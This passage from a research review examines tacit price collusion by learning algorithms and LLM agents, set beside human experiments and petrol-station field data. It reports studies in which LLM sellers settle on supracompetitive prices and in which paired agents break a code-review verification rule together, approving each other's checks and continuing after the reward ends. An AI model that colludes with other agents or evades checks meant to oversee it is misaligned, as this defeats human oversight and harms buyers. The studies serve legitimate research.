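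These results are compatible with those of Keppo and colleagues, who mostly made one seller less patient or less informed. In theory, those changes should lower prices, whereas replacing one model with another can move prices either way. Lee cites a study by Bracale Syrnikov and others of a market where firms choose quantities, in which pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

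Prices settled in only 11 of 100 runs with GPT-5 nano, compared with 102 of 120 without it. GPT-5 nano kept moving its price slightly towards its rivals' prices, and they kept responding. This ranking of models is unlikely to last, because it covers only the cheapest versions available at one time, and small differences in training might change it.

### Rewriting the instructions

If wording has such a large effect, an owner might prevent collusion by forbidding it. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, without explaining how, two patient sellers charged 1.04 instead of 2.31. This is far below the competitive price of 1.47, so the instruction also made the sellers give up ordinary profits, and a firm would have little reason to add such an instruction voluntarily.

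In the quantity-setting study that Lee describes, a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but an external enforcement mechanism did.

Owners are more likely to revise prompts to make more money, and they can use software for this too. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, let two sellers compete in several simulated markets and gave the full record to another language model. That model rewrote the general advice in the sellers' shared prompt, and the process repeated. The sellers' weights never changed, but lessons from one market could carry over to another through the prompt.

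After three revisions, total profit had hardly changed, but prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to what it would earn under a monopoly. Individual profits can move closer to the monopoly level without changing the total if the sellers divide it more equally. Suppose each would earn 5 under a monopoly. Profits of 6 and 2 are off by 1 and 3, while profits of 4 and 4 are off by only 1 each, and both pairs total 8.

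The sellers behaved similarly in markets that had different demand and were not used to revise the prompts. The revised prompts included advice about keeping relative discounts stable and avoiding ties. Tian had told the rewriting model not to use the prompt as a secret channel between the sellers.

The sellers received the same advice from a model that had seen both sides' records, so they were not learning independently. A better test of tacit collusion would give each seller a separate adviser with access only to that seller's own information.

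Tian revised the prompts to raise profit. Fish et al., Heo et al., Keppo et al. and Lee also gave their models a profit goal. These experiments show that prompt wording, patience, information and the choice of model can change prices, but none tests what happens when a language model's goal is to win as many contracts as possible.

### New partners and agents that can talk

The pricing experiments also keep the same sellers together throughout each run, so they cannot separate the effect of repeated competition with the same rivals from the models' general tendencies. A Gemini seller that always opens at 3.00 would also do so against a new rival, but it might cut its price further if its rival changed every few rounds.

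Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, did replace partners, but in a task without prices where the agents could exchange messages. Each agent in a pair checked a piece of computer code for bugs, then approved or rejected its partner's check. A rule required each agent to see a complete log of its partner's check before approving it, but the log was too long to send, and a reward encouraged approval anyway. The experiment used GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

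Once a pair had started breaking the rule together, telling both agents that the reward had ended often did not stop them. They still approved each other's work in 56 to 100 per cent of later rounds, depending on the model. When Cahyono replaced one agent after the reward had ended, the newcomer followed the rule, but the remaining agent often kept breaking it. If the reward continued, many pairs resumed breaking the rule together. Erasing both agents' memories after the reward had ended stopped the rule-breaking completely.

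Agents that can exchange messages can explicitly agree to collude, which makes their case different from tacit collusion. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which language models used messages to collude. A construction bidder that sees only past bids would have to coordinate through its bids.

Cahyono also tried a pricing version with GPT-6-Luna, but it did not give a usable test because new sellers did not start from competitive prices. A high price after a change of partner could therefore have come from either the earlier pairing or the newcomer's own tendency to price high. A better test would start with a model that prices competitively against unfamiliar sellers, let two copies settle on high prices, and then replace one of them.

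## Evidence from people and deployed pricing systems

In experiments with people, researchers can directly set the chance that two participants meet again. The pair plays a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating corresponds to bidding high and defecting to undercutting. After each round, a random draw determines whether they play again, and the probability that they do takes the place of the discount factor δ.

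*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. The table gives its estimates of how often people cooperate in the first round when the payoffs are such that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the probability of another round is at least 0.33.

| Games already played | Probability of another round: 0.105 | 0.5 | 0.895 |
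|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| 6 | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| 14 | 20% | 50% | 81% |

People new to the game hardly respond to the probability of another round, but after 14 games it makes a difference of 61 percentage points in cooperation. Experience lowers cooperation when another round is unlikely and raises it when another round is very likely.

Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), found that people cooperated four times as often when there was a 75% chance of another round as they did in single-round games. They also cooperated more when the end was uncertain than in a fixed series of the same expected length, which fits the theory's prediction that bidders collude less when they know which tender is the last.

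### When cooperation is possible but risky

People often defect even when δ is high enough to sustain cooperation. By the seventh game, 14 per cent cooperated in treatments where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and only 49 per cent in treatments where it could. A better predictor of cooperation is how much a player must trust the partner before cooperation is worth trying.

In the earlier tender, contractors A and B may bid only 106 or 110. Each earns 5 if both bid 110 and 3 if both bid 106, while a lone bid of 106 earns 6. If A is certain that B will follow a grim trigger, A should bid 110 whenever δ is at least 0.33. But B might bid 106 every time, and A would then earn nothing from its first high bid. At a δ of 0.5, A should take that risk only if it thinks B is at least 75 per cent likely to cooperate. At a δ of 0.9, a 15 per cent chance is enough.

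Cooperation is worthwhile only if the other player is likely enough to cooperate too. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that cooperation becomes more common as this required chance falls, especially below 50 per cent. More frequent meetings can therefore encourage high bids even among contractors who could already sustain them, because the loss from a failed attempt is small compared with the profit from a successful one.

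In a 1978 experiment by Roth and Murnighan, people played against a program with a fixed strategy. First-round cooperation rose from 19 per cent when the probability of another round was 0.105 to 36 per cent when it was 0.895. This increase of 17 percentage points is close to the 13 points that Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate for beginners playing other people. The comparison is rough, because Roth and Murnighan gave a prize to the best player instead of paying everyone by score, and their programs did not learn. Lee cites more recent market experiments by Werner (2021) and by Kasberger and others (2026) that compare pricing algorithms with people.

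### Keeping or changing the partner

Duffy and Ochs (2009), whose data the survey includes, tested the effect of keeping the same partner at a δ of 0.9. Some participants kept one partner for a whole game, while others were paired in each round with a random, anonymous member of their group of six or 14. Cooperation rose slightly with experience in the fixed pairs, but in the groups it soon fell to about the level that Dal Bó and Fréchette would expect in single-round games.

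Even these groups could in theory have sustained cooperation, because if everyone who met a defector then defected against all later partners, defection would spread until it reached the person who started it. The participants did not sustain cooperation this way.

Arslan and colleagues found a similar effect among Q-learners, even when they could not see each other's prices. People in these experiments see what their partner did, so a fixed partner can also punish them.

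Knowing how others behaved in the past can partly replace having the same partner every round. Camera and Casari (2009) put people in groups of four and, in one treatment, identified each member and showed what they had done. The table gives the share who cooperated in the second round.

| Whom the partner met in round 1 | Partner had defected | Partner had cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else | 62% | 89% |
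| The same participant | 40% | 96% |

People punished defection against others, but responded about twice as strongly to defection against themselves. If contractors behave the same way, changing which rivals a contractor faces may protect a buyer less when every bid is published with the bidder's name. Larger groups might behave differently, and the payoffs in this experiment favoured cooperation even in a single round.

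### When people cannot be sure who defected

Bidders who see only part of the result have ambiguous evidence about what their rivals did. In an experiment by Aoyagi and others, participants received a report of their partner's choice that was wrong 10 per cent of the time. With a δ of 0.9, first-round cooperation was 65 per cent without errors, 61 per cent when only the recipient saw each report, and 73 per cent when both players saw it. Errors at this rate therefore did little to reduce cooperation.

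Making reports less accurate had a larger effect in an experiment by Matsushima and Toyama. First-round cooperation was 78 per cent when reports were 90 per cent accurate and 44 per cent when they were 60 per cent accurate. For these payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette would expect about 43 per cent cooperation even if the players met only once.

People also become more lenient when reports are noisy. Many wait for two or three bad reports in a row before they punish. A program that had learned a similarly lenient strategy might not react to a single undercut, in which case the forced-deviation test would miss its threat of punishment.

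### Bidding for a contract

In *Price competition and market concentration*, Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000) gave people a task very close to the running example. Each participant bid a whole number from 2 to 100. The lowest bidder earned points equal to the bid, split equally in a tie, and the experimenters paid participants according to their points. The only one-round equilibrium is for everyone to bid 2.

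Each session lasted ten rounds. Participants wrote down their bids before a random draw assigned their rivals, so nobody could aim a low bid at a particular person. The experimenters then posted all the bids on a blackboard. Each cell in the table gives the results of two sessions, with the profit gain Δ calculated from the average winning bid.

| Bidders per contract | People in the session | Average winning bid, round 1 | Average winning bid, round 10 | Δ, round 10 |
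|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 29.7 and 23.0 | 37.8 and 36.0 | 0.37 and 0.35 |
| 2 | 24 | 10.4 and 7.4 | 20.5 and 24.3 | 0.19 and 0.23 |
| 3 | 12 | 21.5 and 16.5 | 5.3 and 3.2 | 0.03 and 0.01 |
| 4 | 12 | 24.0 and 6.3 | 2.0 and 2.4 | 0.00 and 0.00 |

With three or four bidders, the winning bid came close to the competitive level within ten rounds, but with two bidders it stayed far above that level. In one two-bidder session, the average winning bid fell to 16 by round six and then more than doubled.

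This doesn't prove that pairs of bidders were cooperating. Two people who picked numbers at random would produce an average winning bid of about 34.5, close to the result in the smaller sessions. Dufwenberg and Gneezy suggest that occasional odd bids could keep prices up when there are few bidders. Suppose a rival normally bids 2 but has a 3 per cent chance of bidding 100. Against one such rival, a bid of 99 earns 2.97 points on average and a bid of 2 earns only 1.03. Against two such rivals, a bid of 99 wins only if both bid 100, so it earns 0.09 on average.

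In one four-bidder session, half the participants bid 100 in round five. The average winning bid rose to 28 in round six but fell to 2.4 by round ten. Dufwenberg and Gneezy think one participant who repeatedly bid 100 was trying to signal willingness to cooperate.

They also compare their results with a 1963 experiment by Fouraker and Siegel, in which the same two or three people competed throughout. The results were roughly similar, so they conclude that experience affected prices more than a lasting relationship did. In Duffy and Ochs's prisoner's dilemma experiments, by contrast, fixed partners made a large difference. Comparing experiments run decades apart gives weaker evidence than a direct test, and ten rounds may be too few for bidders to develop a pattern of retaliation.

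### More firms and more rounds

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, varied the number of firms in markets where people chose how much to produce. Markets with two firms showed some collusion, and markets with three produced near the one-round equilibrium. Markets with four or five firms were never collusive and often produced more than the equilibrium amount.

Later experiments mostly agree, according to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*. One, by Waichman and others, found more collusion with two firms than with three, but the difference was not statistically significant when the participants were managers.

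These experiments could understate collusion if people need longer to develop it. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated an earlier 1,200-round experiment in which output was very competitive for the first 25 to 50 rounds and then slowly became more collusive. The same happened in their two-firm markets. However, none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and average output in those markets always stayed above the equilibrium amount.

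Playing more rounds thus helped pairs of people collude, but not groups of four. People need far fewer rounds than Q-learners, but a contractor that bids on 100 projects a year would still take 12 years to bid on 1,200.

### Open auctions without talking

Kwasnica and Sherstyuk, in *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, studied people who repeatedly bid on two items in simultaneous open ascending auctions. Participants could communicate only through their bids, yet pairs of bidders often kept prices low.

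In one of the paper's examples, the first bidder values item A at 96 and item B at 72, and the second values them at 6 and 54. If they compete, the first bidder buys both, for 6 and 54. If each instead bids 1 on its preferred item and stops when the other does not challenge it, the seller receives 2 instead of 60. The first bidder would have earned more by competing, 108 instead of 95, but it cannot see the other's values when it decides whether to accept the split.

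Most pairs of bidders divided the items within each auction when the items were worth no more together than apart, but bidders often took turns buying both when owning both brought a bonus. Theory allows the same kind of rotation in repeated tenders, and the participants found it without talking.

The open format helped them because a bidder could see a challenge and answer it before the auction ended, which is impossible in a sealed-bid tender. Real bidders have also used open auctions this way. In 1997, the US telecommunications regulator fined a company $650,000 for disclosing its bidding strategy through the last digits of its bids for radio licences.

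### Petrol stations in Germany

Researchers running laboratory experiments set the costs and payoffs, so they know the competitive price level. Researchers using field data see real prices but often have to infer costs and even who uses pricing software.

The main field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examines German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, and a price-disclosure policy lets stations monitor their rivals. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, explain the method in a 2023 summary with the same title.

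No public record showed which stations had adopted the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in four kinds of behaviour:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to rivals' price changes
- how strongly it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how strongly it responded to local weather

They counted a station as an adopter if the largest changes in at least two of these fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

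Stations that adopt software may differ from others in other ways that affect their margins. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's headquarters might subsidise the software. This could still mislead if headquarters introduced other changes at the same time. But a general change in the brand's pricing would probably also have affected stations without a local competitor, and margins did not rise at those stations.

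Overall, adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none had. These percentages apply to the margin, not the price, so a station that earned 8 cents a litre would earn about 11 cents after a 40 per cent increase.

In an earlier working paper version of the study, Assad and others estimated the overall effect at 9 per cent and the increase in two-station markets at 28 per cent when both stations adopted. Both versions found an effect in the same direction, but its size is uncertain.

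### What the software may have changed

After every station in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but not more likely to follow a price increase. Clark and Ershov compare this to the punishment strategies in theories of collusion. As in the simulations, however, the cuts could be ordinary best responses.

The δ condition does not easily explain why faster responses would raise margins. At 10 per cent annual interest, a one-day delay reduces the value of future profit by less than 0.03 per cent, so stations could already deter a price cut by responding a day later. Software might still raise margins by detecting every cut and responding reliably, which would make retaliation more certain.

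Another possibility is that rivals bought the same software. A shared supplier could combine their data and coordinate their prices. This would differ from separate programs learning to collude. The study's data do not show whether competing stations used the same supplier. In 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs in more than 20 US lawsuits made a similar claim about RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords.

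The suppliers say their programs learn from past prices and sales to maximise profit. The German study compares stations with and without such software, so it cannot show what would happen if the owners rewarded the programs for sales volume instead.

### Petrol stations in Sweden and Australia

Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, had better data on software, showing which algorithm each Swedish petrol station used and when from 2021 to 2023. Only a handful of stations used AI. They changed their prices much more often and charged relatively high prices during the afternoon peak, but their margins were somewhat lower on average.

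This does not necessarily contradict the German result. So few stations used AI that most of them probably competed against stations without it, and in Germany margins did not rise when only some local rivals had adopted it.

Three of Sweden's four major fuel chains used pricing algorithms with fixed rules. In markets with two stations, algorithms responded to price cuts faster than people did. Someone may have written a quick response to undercutting into the rules, so it is not reliable evidence that software has learned to collude.

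High margins are not a reliable sign either. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports that six large petrol retailers in Melbourne shared price information on a private platform and that margins rose by about 30 per cent over seven years, which it attributes to coordination through the platform. The case also shows that more than four firms can coordinate if they have a good way to observe and signal prices, which laboratory participants usually lacked.

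### Online retailers that change prices at different speeds

Brown and MacKay (2023) find that when some sellers adopt faster pricing technology than their rivals, prices rise for all of them.

Suppose two online shops have no costs, and each sells

30 − 3 × own price + 2 × rival's price

If both shops set prices at the same time, each charges 7.50 and earns about 169. Suppose instead that one shop changes its price once a week, while the other uses software that immediately responds with its most profitable price. The slow shop knows that the fast one will follow it part of the way up, so it raises its price to 8.57. The fast shop charges 7.86. The slow shop earns 171 and the fast one 185, so both gain at their customers' expense.

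Neither shop gives up immediate profit to punish the other or needs to care about the following week. An observer seeing a fast seller track a slow one at high prices could easily mistake their behavior for tacit collusion.

The effect occurs only if some customers don't buy from the cheapest shop. Otherwise, the fast shop would undercut any high price and take every sale, so the slow shop would have no reason to raise its price. A sealed tender also prevents the effect, because neither contractor sees the other's bid before the deadline.

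Chen and others showed in 2016 that automatic repricing was widespread on Amazon. Lee also cites a 2022 study by Musolff that found repricing patterns consistent with tacit collusion. These patterns would be stronger evidence of collusion if they persisted among sellers that reprice equally fast, because differences in speed then couldn't explain the high prices.

### Field evidence from tenders

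Kwasnica and Sherstyuk cite field studies, published between 1985 and 1999, that show collusion in real tenders for state highway and school milk contracts. The bidders were people, and the studies predate the current generation of learning software. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk add that researchers who cannot see what an item is worth to each buyer may confuse collusion with low valuations. In a tender, the equivalent unknown is each bidder's costs.

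To test the two goals in the field, researchers would need a construction contractor's bids and cost estimates from before and after it switched its software from maximising profit to maximising wins. They would also need to know how often it bid against the same rivals and whether those rivals changed their software at the same time. If the contractor switched because work had become scarce, its bids might have fallen anyway, so researchers would have to compare it with similar contractors that kept the profit goal.
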